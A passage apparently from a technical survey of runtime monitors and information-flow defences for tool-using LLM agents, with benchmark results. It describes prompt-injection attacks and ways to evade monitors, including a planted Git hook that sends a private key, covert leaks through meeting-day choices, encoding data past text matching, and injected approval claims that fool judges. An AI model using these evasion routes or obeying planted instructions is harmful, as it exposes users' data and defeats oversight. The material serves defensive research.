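The guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile, and regardless of what the monitor decides. They assume that no other channel exists, that the host computer and the monitor work correctly, and that the model provider does not collude with the attacker, because the provider's traffic counts as internal. They do not cover escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels or harm caused by the text of the agent's answer.

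Confinement does not determine which effects the monitor should release. For that, Kairos applies a written policy to each effect, in this order:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. The monitor checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source.
3. It checks whether the data in the effect may go to that destination.

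If the effect passes both checks, the monitor releases it. Otherwise, the monitor defers the decision. For instance, it normally releases a request to an address in the user's task immediately, but defers the decision on the same request to an address found in an email.

A "decision oracle" then releases or refuses each deferred effect. The oracle can be a person, but in the tests it was a second language model, which had no tools and received the user's task, the trace and the origin of each value. The oracle cannot allow anything the policy refuses, and the monitor treats an unreadable answer as a refusal.

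How the monitor holds an effect depends on what the agent needs in order to continue.

| Type of effect | Example | While the decision is open |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | Changing a file in the project folder | The change applies to a copy that only the agent can use |
| Stalled | A request whose reply only reports success | The request waits, and the agent receives a stand-in reply |
| Blocking | Fetching a web page | The agent waits, because it needs the real reply |

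The prototype classifies web requests by HTTP method. Requests that fetch content are blocking, and requests that change something can stall. For a blocking effect, the monitor is still a gate, but it can consult the oracle before answering.

After a deferral, the agent works with the copy and the stand-in replies, and its later effects may build on them. The monitor therefore holds these effects as a group and must settle the group before anything based on a stand-in leaves the machine. If the monitor refuses a held effect, it discards the staged changes and the waiting request. It cannot remove the stand-in from the model's conversation, so it notifies the agent that the effect did not take place. The prototype keeps only one group open, so the monitor must decide earlier if another effect needs holding.

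### A planted commit hook

The main example in *Kairos* involves a pre-commit hook, a script that the version-control program Git runs before it records a change. Alice asks an agent to set up a code repository. The agent reads a guide in which an attacker, Eve, tells it to install such a hook.

The text of the hook comes from an untrusted source, so the policy cannot approve the file change, but refusing it would break many legitimate installations, because setup guides often include hooks. The monitor therefore defers the decision and stages the file. When the agent later commits its work, Git runs the hook, which tries to send Alice's private key to Eve, and the policy refuses the request. Based on this evidence, the oracle discards the staged file, so the hook never reaches the real project folder.

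A gate would have had to decide when the agent wrote the file, before this evidence existed. Holding helps here because the hook acts early. A hook that stayed inactive for a week would probably produce no evidence before the task ended and the monitor had to settle the group.

### Attack success and completed work

The designers tested Kairos on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle. They compared it with a strict configuration that refuses every effect the policy would defer, and with two earlier defences, Progent and CaMeL. Progent limits tool calls with a policy that a language model derives from the task. CaMeL turns the task into a program and runs it under data-flow rules.

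| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, strict | Similar to Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |

The gap between 82.7% and 85.1% is too small to mean much in single runs of 97 tasks. The strict configuration is a more informative comparison because it stopped about as many attacks as the full system but completed half as many harmless tasks. So the policy provided the security, and deferral with the oracle recovered the lost tasks. In harmless runs, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the oracle, and the oracle refused only one of the rest.

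Holding effects reduced task completion more on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that the agent cannot plan in advance. The attack success rate fell to 1.7%, from a published 37.8% for an undefended agent. But under attack the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

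The designers also tested the defence with AutoDojo, in which a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds to defeat the defence. These attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, against 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's own. The attacker could observe only whether an attack had worked. An attacker who knew the policy and the oracle could probably succeed more often, so 8.8% is a lower bound.

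Kairos adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a network request, far less time than a model takes to reply. Calls to the oracle increased token use by 17.7% in harmless runs and 33.6% under attack.

None of the attack results come from a test of the isolation boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so the evaluation replaced the virtual machine with an adapter that turned each tool call into an event. This let the policy use tool names and arguments that the real boundary does not reveal. Only the quality of the release decisions was measured, on three benchmarks, and the case for confinement is an argument from the design. The measurement also assumes that the agent does not disguise data. Kairos identifies a trusted value by comparing text while ignoring spaces and capitalization, and it looks for sensitive text in a similar way. A hostile agent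 could defeat this matching by encoding Alice's key, and the monitor might then approve the outgoing request.

### When a payment cannot wait

Kairos holds an effect until there is evidence about whether it is harmful. It could also hold a payment until the assistant has written the confirmation, returning a placeholder reply in the meantime, like the "queued" message that a mandatory results automaton can return.

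But suppose the confirmation must quote a receipt number from the payment service. The number does not exist until the service has made the payment, so the transfer is now a blocking effect. If the monitor holds the transfer until it sees the confirmation, neither call can ever go out. The monitor cannot make up a number, because the customer would receive it. For the transfer, the monitor can therefore act only as a gate.

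The company could avoid part of the problem by having the assistant write the confirmation with a blank for the number. The monitor would then send the transfer, fill in the blank and send the email. But the payment and the email still go through different services, so if the mail service fails after the payment, the customer has no confirmation. The theory of edit automata does not cover this case, because in that model a released action always takes effect.

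Some recent systems treat a group of tool calls as a transaction, as databases do. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stages irreversible effects and checks the combined sequence of steps before releasing any of those effects. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets reversible effects take place early and compensates for them, where possible, if the transaction fails. It releases irreversible effects only when the transaction commits. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a transaction commits only if the run meets the conditions of the task. Otherwise, the system rolls back the transaction's effects or compensates for them.

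If the company compensates by reversing an unconfirmed payment, the trace still contains a payment without a confirmation, so the company would have to settle for a weaker rule, that every payment is eventually confirmed or reversed. This rule also imposes a duty to act, and the reversal may fail too.

### Three substitutes for a duty

If the payment has to come before the confirmation, the company can replace the duty to confirm with a rule that a monitor can enforce. The table shows three versions of such a rule.

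| Substitute | Rule that the monitor enforces | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline, counted in calls | At most four other calls come between a payment and the next confirmation | The assistant pays and then stops |
| A monitor that performs the duty | The assistant or the monitor confirms each payment within ten minutes | The mail service is down |
| A refusal to start | No payment begins without a checked plan that includes its confirmation | The assistant pays and then abandons the plan |

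A **deadline** counted in calls is a safety property, like the five-call limit on the card freeze, and it has the same weakness, because an assistant that stops proposing calls never breaks it. A deadline in minutes would cover this case. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) lists wall-clock limits among the properties worth specifying for agents, but a monitor that can only refuse calls cannot enforce them, for the same reason that it cannot enforce the 60-second freeze.

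**The monitor can perform the duty itself.** It can send a standard message when the ten minutes are almost over, much as the proactive monitors of Hublet and colleagues freeze a card. It takes the amount and receipt number from the payment service's reply, so the customer gets a confirmation even if the assistant has crashed. This works for duties that fixed code can carry out, such as confirming a $400 payment, but not for answering the question in the customer's last email. The message must also follow the other rules. Under the read-then-send rule, the monitor may not write to Ms Ortega after the assistant has read her file, unless the company exempts standard confirmations.

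The simplest version of a duty to act requires a step before the payment instead of after it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines five "obligations", each requiring a matching approval, consent or confirmation to appear in the trace before a risky action, such as a transfer or a deletion. Barke and Murali also use the word "obligation" for a confirmation that must come before an exchange of goods. These rules prohibit an action until the earlier step has happened, so a gate can enforce them. The company could similarly forbid any payment that the assistant has not announced to the customer, but the assistant might then announce a refund that never arrives.

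A gate can also refuse a payment if another rule would block its confirmation. In the refund example, the assistant reads Ms Ortega's file and pays her, but the read-then-send rule blocks the confirmation email. To prevent this, the gate can forbid payments after the assistant has read a customer file, and forbid reading customer files while a payment is unconfirmed. Both restrictions are safety properties, and they ensure that a confirmation is always permitted, but not that the assistant sends one. They also prevent the assistant from looking up a customer and paying a refund in the same run, so the company may have to revise its rules.

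*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a complete plan before the agent makes its first call. The agent writes the plan as a loop-free graph of tool calls and conditions, and an automatic verifier examines every path. One of the tested rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that has access only to past events cannot ensure this when it allows the write, but the verifier can reject a plan in which a successful path omits the later read. For the refund, it would reject any plan that could call `transfer` and then finish without calling `send_email`.

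This guarantee applies to the plan. During the run, the agent normally treats the plan as guidance, while a monitor checks each call against the rules. The system also checks for outstanding duties when the task ends, but by then the payment has gone out. If no plan passes within a fixed number of attempts, the system continues with a partly verified one. Only a strict mode requires a fully verified plan and blocks calls that depart from it. Even that mode cannot make the agent take the next step.

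He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four models and found no violations of the rules. This is not very surprising, because the monitor blocks calls that break the same formal rules, some of which they corrected while auditing the results. With the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of retail tasks, well above the other defences tested. It completed only 18.6% of a third set of tasks, which involved files, documents and a terminal. Without guardrails, the same model completed 30.2% of that set, but completed only 11.6% of it without a violation.

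### Why a monitor cannot make an agent finish

A company can specify in advance a duty to confirm payments, and fixed code can carry it out. The monitor cannot, however, ensure that the assistant completes whatever task the user has set. If the assistant responds to every refusal and reminder by reading the inbox again, the monitor can block that call, return an explanation, prompt the model again or end the run, but none of these actions makes the payment to Ms Ortega.

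The monitor could instead make the missing calls itself. It would then have to determine from the user's request which calls complete the task, which is the job the company gave the model. The monitor would then contain a second agent, which the company would have to trust like the rest of the monitor, although nobody could verify it in the same way. For some tasks, no sequence of calls would succeed, for example because the recipient has closed the account.

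A monitor can still avoid making matters worse. Barke and Murali distinguish violations a run can recover from, such as a skipped check, from those past a point of no return, such as an email that has disclosed private information. They recommend repairing or replanning the run in the first case, and aborting, escalating or restarting it in the second. An unconfirmed payment has features of both, because the money has gone but a confirmation at any later time can still satisfy the rule. The assistant can't send that confirmation once the run ends, so before ending it, the monitor should pass the duty to a person or program that can carry it out.

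## Information flow, from noninterference to labelled tool calls (1982–2026)

The salary-secrecy rule is hard to enforce for a different reason from the pay-then-confirm rule: it depends on runs that never happen.

### Two runs and one secret

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined this kind of secrecy in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can observe. For the salary-secrecy rule, the secret input is the salary file, and the observer is anyone outside the company who receives email. Write E(s, x) for the sequence of outgoing emails when the file contains s and all other inputs are x. If the assistant's behaviour depends only on its inputs, noninterference requires

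E(s, x) = E(s′, x) for all s, s′ and x.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to invite Ms Ortega to a meeting, and a planted instruction makes it choose the day according to whether the sales director earns more than $100,000.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Salary in the file | $120,000 | $90,000 |
| Call 1 | `read_inbox()` | `read_inbox()` |
| Call 2 | `read_file("salaries.xlsx")` | `read_file("salaries.xlsx")` |
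| Call 3 | `send_email("ortega@mail.example", "Could we meet on Tuesday?")` | `send_email("ortega@mail.example", "Could we meet on Thursday?")` |

Neither email mentions money, and either would look harmless to a reviewer. But the emails differ even though the inputs differ only in the salary file, so a recipient who knows about the instruction learns whether the salary is above $100,000.

No predicate P on single traces can express this rule. An assistant that always proposes Tuesday reveals nothing, and it produces run A when the file lists $120,000, so P must be true of run A. An assistant that always proposes Thursday also reveals nothing, so P must be true of run B. An assistant that produces both runs would then satisfy P, although it leaks the secret. The rule is therefore not a property, and John McLean showed in 1994 that information-flow policies in general are not properties. Schneider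 concluded that no execution monitor can enforce them exactly.

Michael Clarkson and Schneider later named the wider class in *Hyperproperties* (2010). A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, which Schneider had called a policy. They also extended safety to this class. A hyperproperty is hypersafety if every violation shows in a finite set of finite prefixes that nothing added later can repair. Noninterference for a deterministic assistant is hypersafety, and two prefixes are enough to show a violation. A monitor that could watch runs A and B together would catch the leak at call 3, but only one of them happens.

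One remedy is secure multi-execution, which Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens introduced in 2010. It makes both happen by running a program once for each level of secrecy. The company would run one copy of the assistant with an empty salary file and send only the emails that copy writes. A second copy would receive the real file and write documents for internal use. The emails cannot depend on the salaries, because the copy that writes them never receives them. If the assistant already complied, its emails stay the same.

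For a language model, this roughly doubles the computation for each task. A model's output is also partly random, so the two copies may diverge. For example, the internal copy could record a meeting on a day the other copy never proposed.

### Labels as a stricter rule

A monitor that watches a single run can enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy. The usual method, which follows Dorothy Denning's work of 1976, attaches a label to every piece of data. The labels have a partial order, from less to more restrictive. When a program computes z from x and y, z receives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both of theirs, called their join:

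ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

With only two labels, "public" and "secret", anything computed partly from secret data is secret. A finer scheme labels data with the set of people who may read it. Data computed from several sources gets the join of their labels, which is the intersection of the sets. If the payroll manager and the finance director may read the salary file, and the finance director and the sales team may read a customer list, only the finance director may read a document based on both. The monitor then allows an email only if every recipient is in the reader set of its contents.

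In the strictest version, everything the assistant does after reading the salary file counts as secret, so the monitor blocks all outgoing email from then on. Like the read-then-send rule, this policy is a safety property, and it implies noninterference. Two runs that differ only in the salary file are identical until the assistant reads it, so they send the same emails up to that point and none afterwards. The monitor must also keep the label on stored data. If the assistant saves notes about salaries and reads them in a later run, the monitor must block email in that run too.

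The cost is that the monitor also blocks email unrelated to salaries. More precise labels block less, but they can miss leaks. Consider a program with this line:

```
if salary > 100000: day = "Tuesday" else: day = "Thursday"
```

The program copies no part of the salary into `day`, so a monitor that follows only copied data labels `day` public. Information that travels through a program's choices in this way is called an implicit flow. A compiler can detect it by examining both branches, but nobody can do the same for a choice made inside a language model.

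### One context, one label

A model receives the whole conversation before each reply, and any part of it may affect any word of the reply. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each reply the join of the labels of everything the model received. The labels track trust as well as secrecy. Data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

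Their monitor checks two kinds of rule before a tool call. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the call. It allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. Calls to some tools must satisfy one rule, and calls to others must satisfy a combination.

With one label for the whole conversation, a single email from a stranger makes everything after it untrusted. The monitor then blocks consequential actions for the rest of the run, including those the user requested. The first two rows of this table show the effect on harmless tasks in AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model.

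| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules enforced | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES, in the last row, is Costa and colleagues' own system, which keeps much of the untrusted data out of the conversation.

### Keeping data away from the planner

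*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, presents a system called CaMeL. Like FIDES, CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern of 2023. One model plans the task and requests tool calls. Another, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but has no tools. The software stores untrusted results in variables, and the planner can pass a variable to a tool by name without receiving its contents.

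CaMeL strictly separates the two. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes its plan as independent of the results that tools return during the run. An email can therefore change the values that pass through the plan, such as the text of a summary, but not its steps. This rules out tasks whose next step depends on what an email says, which may partly explain why CaMeL completed so few harmless tasks in the tests of *Kairos*.

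FIDES is more flexible. It hides a value only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive, and it lets the planner look at a hidden value if the planner accepts that label. Suppose a user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can handle this in five steps:

1. The planner calls the email tool and receives the name of a variable in place of the emails.
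2. It asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request and allows only "true" or "false" as an answer.
3. It looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is "true", it asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The planner has received only one bit of untrusted information, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a true-or-false answer but reject free text. An attacker could still deceive the quarantined model into extracting the wrong date, unless the policy also requires trusted arguments. One bit can also reveal which side of $100,000 a salary is on, so a company should not relax its secrecy rules for true-or-false answers.

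Costa and colleagues state that FIDES enforces "explicit secrecy", which covers the data that flows into each call but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose two public variables contain invitations for Tuesday and Thursday, and the planner has read the salary file. The monitor blocks any invitation the planner then writes itself, because that text receives the secret label. But the planner can still send one of the stored invitations, which is public and passes the secrecy check, although the choice between them reveals the secret. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block every publicly visible action after any read of secret data. This is the strict version of the salary rule, which Costa and colleagues rejected as too restrictive.

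In the AgentDojo tests, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never against either agent with the rules enforced. But the benchmark's data has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of its attacks uses. The results therefore show that the rules work when the labels are right, but not that a company could label its own data as accurately.

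With the rules enforced, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the harmless tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and 16 points more with the stronger reasoning model o1. It did worse on travel tasks with GPT-4o, partly because that model often misused the variables. With o1, its score on travel rose from 41% to 68%.

Labels also do not ensure that an agent makes sensible decisions. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted descriptions of the transactions, so the agent judged by the amounts alone, decided that a large transaction was suspicious, and changed the password. No rule forbade this, because no untrusted data had influenced the decision.

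### Fewer questions for the user

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons undervalue labels. An agent without labels usually has to ask a person before each consequential action, whereas one with labels has to ask only when a call fails a check. Using o3-mini, they counted the approvals each agent needed in the AgentDojo tasks it completed. The ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals on average across the whole benchmark, and FIDES needed 18.8. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%.

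Their own system, PRUDENTIA, raised that last figure to 59.1% by informing the planner about the labels and rules, so it could avoid calls that would fail. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which it then treats as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. The counts assume that people approve legitimate requests and reject harmful ones. Endorsing data is riskier than approving a call, because if the user overlooks an instruction planted in the email, that instruction becomes trusted.

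Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let PRUDENTIA's users remove the secrecy label from data in general, because whether to release private information depends on the situation. Users approve each call instead.

### What a refusal reveals

Labels follow the data that tools return, but a refused call returns no data to label. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out that the agent can still learn from the refusal. If a monitor answers "permission denied" for a protected file and "not found" for a missing one, the agent learns whether the file exists, which is an implicit flow through the monitor's decision. The agent can then mention this in an email that passes every check because it contains no labelled data.

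Chinaei's remedy is the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which records calls and their results in a graph and adds a node for each refused call. Since nobody can determine whether a refusal influenced the model, ARM assumes that it influenced the next call and links the refused call to that one. ARM refuses any call that such a link leads to.

Chinaei tested ARM on three scenarios written for the purpose, without a model in the loop. ARM blocked the attack in all three, including one that relied on a refusal. A simpler monitor that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the run missed them all. This shows that the graph can represent the problem, but the test did not measure how much legitimate work ARM would block, which could be a great deal. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can miss a leak that takes several steps and can stop a harmless call merely because it follows a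 refusal. Applied literally, the published algorithm also makes this second refusal a node linked to the next call, so one refusal could block everything the agent tries afterwards.

Noninterference suggests another approach, making refusals independent of the secret. If the monitor gives the same answer whether or not the file exists, the agent learns nothing from the answer. The strict salary rule meets this condition because its refusals depend only on whether the assistant has read the file. A monitor that searched outgoing emails for real salaries would not meet it, because refusing an email would confirm that its salary figure was correct.

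### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

The integrity version of noninterference requires that untrusted inputs not influence trusted outputs. Useful agents routinely violate this, for example by paying the amount stated on an invoice that an outsider wrote. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) proposes judging the agent against a reference agent instead. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor and reads the same kinds of content, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

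For a run τ, let T(τ) be the trusted inputs, and let TE(τ) be the trusted inputs and the agent's effects in the order they occurred. The agent has relative integrity if, for all of its completed runs τ₁ and τ₂,

T(τ₁) = T(τ₂) and TE(τ₁) ≠ TE(τ₂) ⇒ the reference can produce both TE(τ₁) and TE(τ₂).

If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different effects, something else caused the difference, normally the attacker's text. The reference must then be able to produce the same effects, though it may need different untrusted text.

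Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains the instruction "also pay Mallory £1000" and the agent obeys, the agent fails the test, because the reference makes only one payment, whatever the invoice contains. An agent that obeys "change the payee to Mallory" passes, because the reference would make the same payment if Mallory's name were in the payee field. The attacker gains nothing by planting that instruction instead of filling in the field. The weakness is that the plan pays whoever the invoice names, so the company has to correct the plan, for example by accepting only known payees.

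Relative integrity is a hyperproperty, because whether one run is acceptable depends on whether another run exists. An agent that always pays Mallory, regardless of the invoice, satisfies relative integrity because no attacker controls its bug. Most of Dongol's proofs use a stricter condition, that the reference can reproduce every run of the agent. This condition applies to each run separately and implies relative integrity, much as the strict salary rule implies noninterference.

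Dongol also uses relative secrecy, in which the agent may leak only what the reference would leak. A third condition, relative robustness, requires relative integrity and also requires the reference to reproduce each leak together with the effects of the same runs. The table shows the verdicts on formal models of four cases.

| Case | Secrecy | Integrity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill makes a banking agent pay the attacker as well | Holds | Fails | Fails |
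| An email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot put user data in an image's web address | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| A code comment makes GitHub Copilot turn off approvals and run a command | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| An email makes a support agent accept any customer's identity | Holds | Holds | Fails |

In the second case, Copilot's answers may contain images anyway, so the attack adds no new kind of action and only the secrecy test detects it. A company that checks only for unrequested actions by an agent would miss such a leak. The dual-model pattern can fail in the same way, because a planted instruction can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the plan was going to send, unless labels stop the reply.

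In the fourth case, a model decides whether an email contains the customer's credential. The agent passes the first two tests because the reference also confirms correct credentials and answers honest customers. But the same planted sentence works on the agent for every customer, which no single email does with the reference. Comparing the credential in ordinary code fixes this.

Dongol proves that a "fence" gives all three guarantees, whatever the model does. The fence withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call, at or before the first read of untrusted text. A fence set after that read can be too late. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has verified all the results except some checks on recorded game data. The results concern simplified models of the products, and the theorem assumes a plan fixed in advance. The fence also stops the banking agent from paying the legitimate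 bill. A list of known payees blocks less, but it does not prevent a second payment to a payee on the list.

### The verdict on the salary-secrecy rule

A monitor that watches a single run cannot enforce the salary-secrecy rule exactly, but it can enforce the stricter rule that no email leaves the company once the assistant has read the salary file or anything derived from it. This stricter rule covers only email, so the company would need a similar restriction on transfers, whose amounts could carry the same information.

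The company can avoid much of the overhead by dividing the work between an assistant that handles payroll but cannot send email outside the company and one that writes to customers but cannot open the salary file. As in secure multi-execution, the assistant that writes the emails never receives the secret, but the company does not have to run every task twice. The separation fails if the payroll assistant can leave notes or calendar entries that the email assistant reads, so those need labels too.

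Human approval is a weaker solution. A reviewer can stop an email that states a salary. But the reviewer, like the monitor, sees only one run, and would probably approve an email that reads "Could we meet on Tuesday?"

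## Fallible judgements and agents that react to refusals (2026)

The personal-data rule is a safety property, so it looks easier to enforce than the salary-secrecy rule. A gate could enforce it exactly if it could always determine whether the recipient is on the approved list and whether the email contains personal data. The gate can look up the recipient, but no program can reliably tell whether an email contains personal data. For example, "The customer from Tuesday is back in hospital" includes no name or number, but it reveals information about the customer's health to a recipient who knows who came on Tuesday.

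The company therefore needs a judge to estimate whether an email contains personal data. The gate can then exactly enforce a different rule, that emails flagged by the judge never go to unapproved recipients. How well this protects personal data depends on how often the judge is wrong.

### Misses and false blocks

In Ray's model, the judge gives each proposed call a score s between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks the call if s is at least a threshold θ. The gate can make two kinds of error:

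miss rate β(θ) = P(s < θ | the call violates the rule)

false-block rate α(θ) = P(s ≥ θ | the call complies)

Suppose a judge can give only three scores, and the company tests it on 200 emails to unapproved recipients, half of which contain personal data.

| Score | Emails with personal data | Emails without |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 5 |
| Medium | 25 | 15 |
| Low | 5 | 80 |

If the gate blocks only high scores, it misses 30% of violations and blocks 5% of compliant emails. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 5% and blocks 20%. To miss none, it has to block everything. Blocking medium scores at random half the time gives rates in between, so the gate misses 17.5% of violations and blocks 12.5% of compliant emails.

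The trade-off curve gives the lowest false-block rate that any gate using only these scores can achieve for each miss rate the company will accept. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), the best gate blocks scores in order, starting with those that have the highest ratio of violations to compliant calls. In the example, the ratios are 14 for high scores, 1.7 for medium and 0.06 for low.

A gate can improve on the curve only with more information, such as whether the assistant has opened a customer file. Extra information never makes the best possible rule worse, but a particular judge may use it badly.

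Anthropic faced this trade-off with its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who see many such requests stop paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a classifier judges the calls instead. The blog gu-log (2026) relays Anthropic's error rates. The classifier's first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The full system wrongly flagged only 0.4%, so it interrupts users far less often. It missed 17% of the oversteps, though that is only about nine cases.

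BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of a stress test, reports a miss rate of 81.0% and a false-block rate of 19.8% for 253 actions. A miss rate depends on both the judge and the calls it judges, and the two miss rates come from different sets of actions, so they do not contradict each other.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, but the gap suggests that people examine individual requests less carefully than plans.

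### From one call to a whole run

A low miss rate per call can still produce a high risk per run. If a run contains H violating calls and the judge misses each one independently with probability β, the probability of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − β)^H.

With a miss rate of 5% and 20 violating calls, the probability of missing at least one violation is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep that risk at 5%, the company would need a judge that misses only about 0.26% of violations. If each of the 20 calls instead has a 10% chance of being a violation, the risk with the original judge falls to 9.5%.

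The 64% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the assistant proposes 20 copies of the same email and the judge gives each copy the same score, the gate blocks all of them or none, and the risk that any get through stays at 5%. An attacker who can reword the email after each refusal may succeed more than 64% of the time.

### A certificate for the miss rate

Ray uses conformal calibration, a statistical method, to choose a threshold from examples without assuming independence:

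1. Collect n calls that violate the rule, and have the judge score them.
2. Choose δ, the highest acceptable probability that a run contains a missed violation, and H, the maximum number of calls in a run.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is 0, block everything.

The method assumes that future violations are exchangeable with the examples, which means that every ordering of the examples and a new violation is equally likely. The new violation's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The gate misses it only if it ranks among the lowest k, and the probability of that is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most δ/H. Adding this risk over H calls gives a total of at most δ. The bound is an average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher risk.

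With 99 examples, a target of 5% and one call per run, k is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. With 20 calls per run, k is 0.25, which rounds down to 0, so the gate blocks everything. The company would need at least 399 examples to avoid this. It could instead calibrate on whole runs, which removes the division by H, but then its recorded runs must be exchangeable with future ones.

A gate that blocks everything satisfies the certificate because it misses no violations. All 23 of Ray's judges blocked everything at a target of 5% because each calibration used only about half of the test's 35 violations, and a threshold above zero requires at least 19.

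### What the judges could distinguish

The 23 judges included open and closed language models and a dedicated safety classifier. Each scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were user tasks, treated as compliant, and 35 were attacker goals, treated as violations. The probability that a judge scored a random violation above a random user task ranged from 66.0% to 85.8%. Guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently better.

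The judge Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations at a target miss rate of 10%, but it blocked 78% of the user tasks. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the test could not establish that it met the target. Judges did much better on a separate set of 60 tool calls in which violations were easier to recognise. On that set, a 7-billion-parameter model blocked only 3% of compliant calls at the 10% target.

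The AgentDojo test was hard partly because the judges read only short instructions, without the conversation around them. An instruction to send a file may be legitimate if it comes from the user but an attack if it comes from a stranger. Ray used 123 pairs of identical calls to test whether judges can take the instruction's source into account. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108.

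Judges also err when they have context. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a trained judge for tool calls and sorts 575 of the judge's errors by cause. In 79 of them, the context looked suspicious but the agent had handled it safely, and in 47, the risk built up over several steps.

### Altering what the judge reads

The certificate fails if an attacker can change what the judge reads. Suppose the assistant proposes an email containing a customer's address. The judge also reads a tool result in which an attacker has planted a claim that an administrator approved the email. The claim doesn't change the email or its effect, but it may lower the email's score below the threshold. The violation is no longer exchangeable with the company's examples, because none of them contained such a claim.

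If η is the most that an attacker's changes can raise the miss rate for one call, the bound on the risk for a run rises from δ to

δ + Hη,

or to 100% if the sum is larger. For example, if δ is 5% and η is 30 percentage points, the bound is 35% for one call and useless for four.

Ray measured the effect by appending a 16-token claim of administrator approval to each of the 35 violations. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B's rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and two of them, both Claude models, missed slightly fewer violations than before.

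The company can restore the certificate by calibrating to a stricter target, δ/H − η, if it knows an upper limit on η that is below δ/H. But a test like this one gives only a lower limit on η, because another text might work better. The daily cap does not have this weakness because a claim of approval does not change an amount.

### Combining uncertain facts

A judge's uncertainty can also build up as data moves between files. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* computes an upper bound on the probability that a call violates the policy. In one example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B, and prepares to send the combined file to a vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

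If the three facts are independent, redacted file A is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The combined file is then sensitive with probability

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

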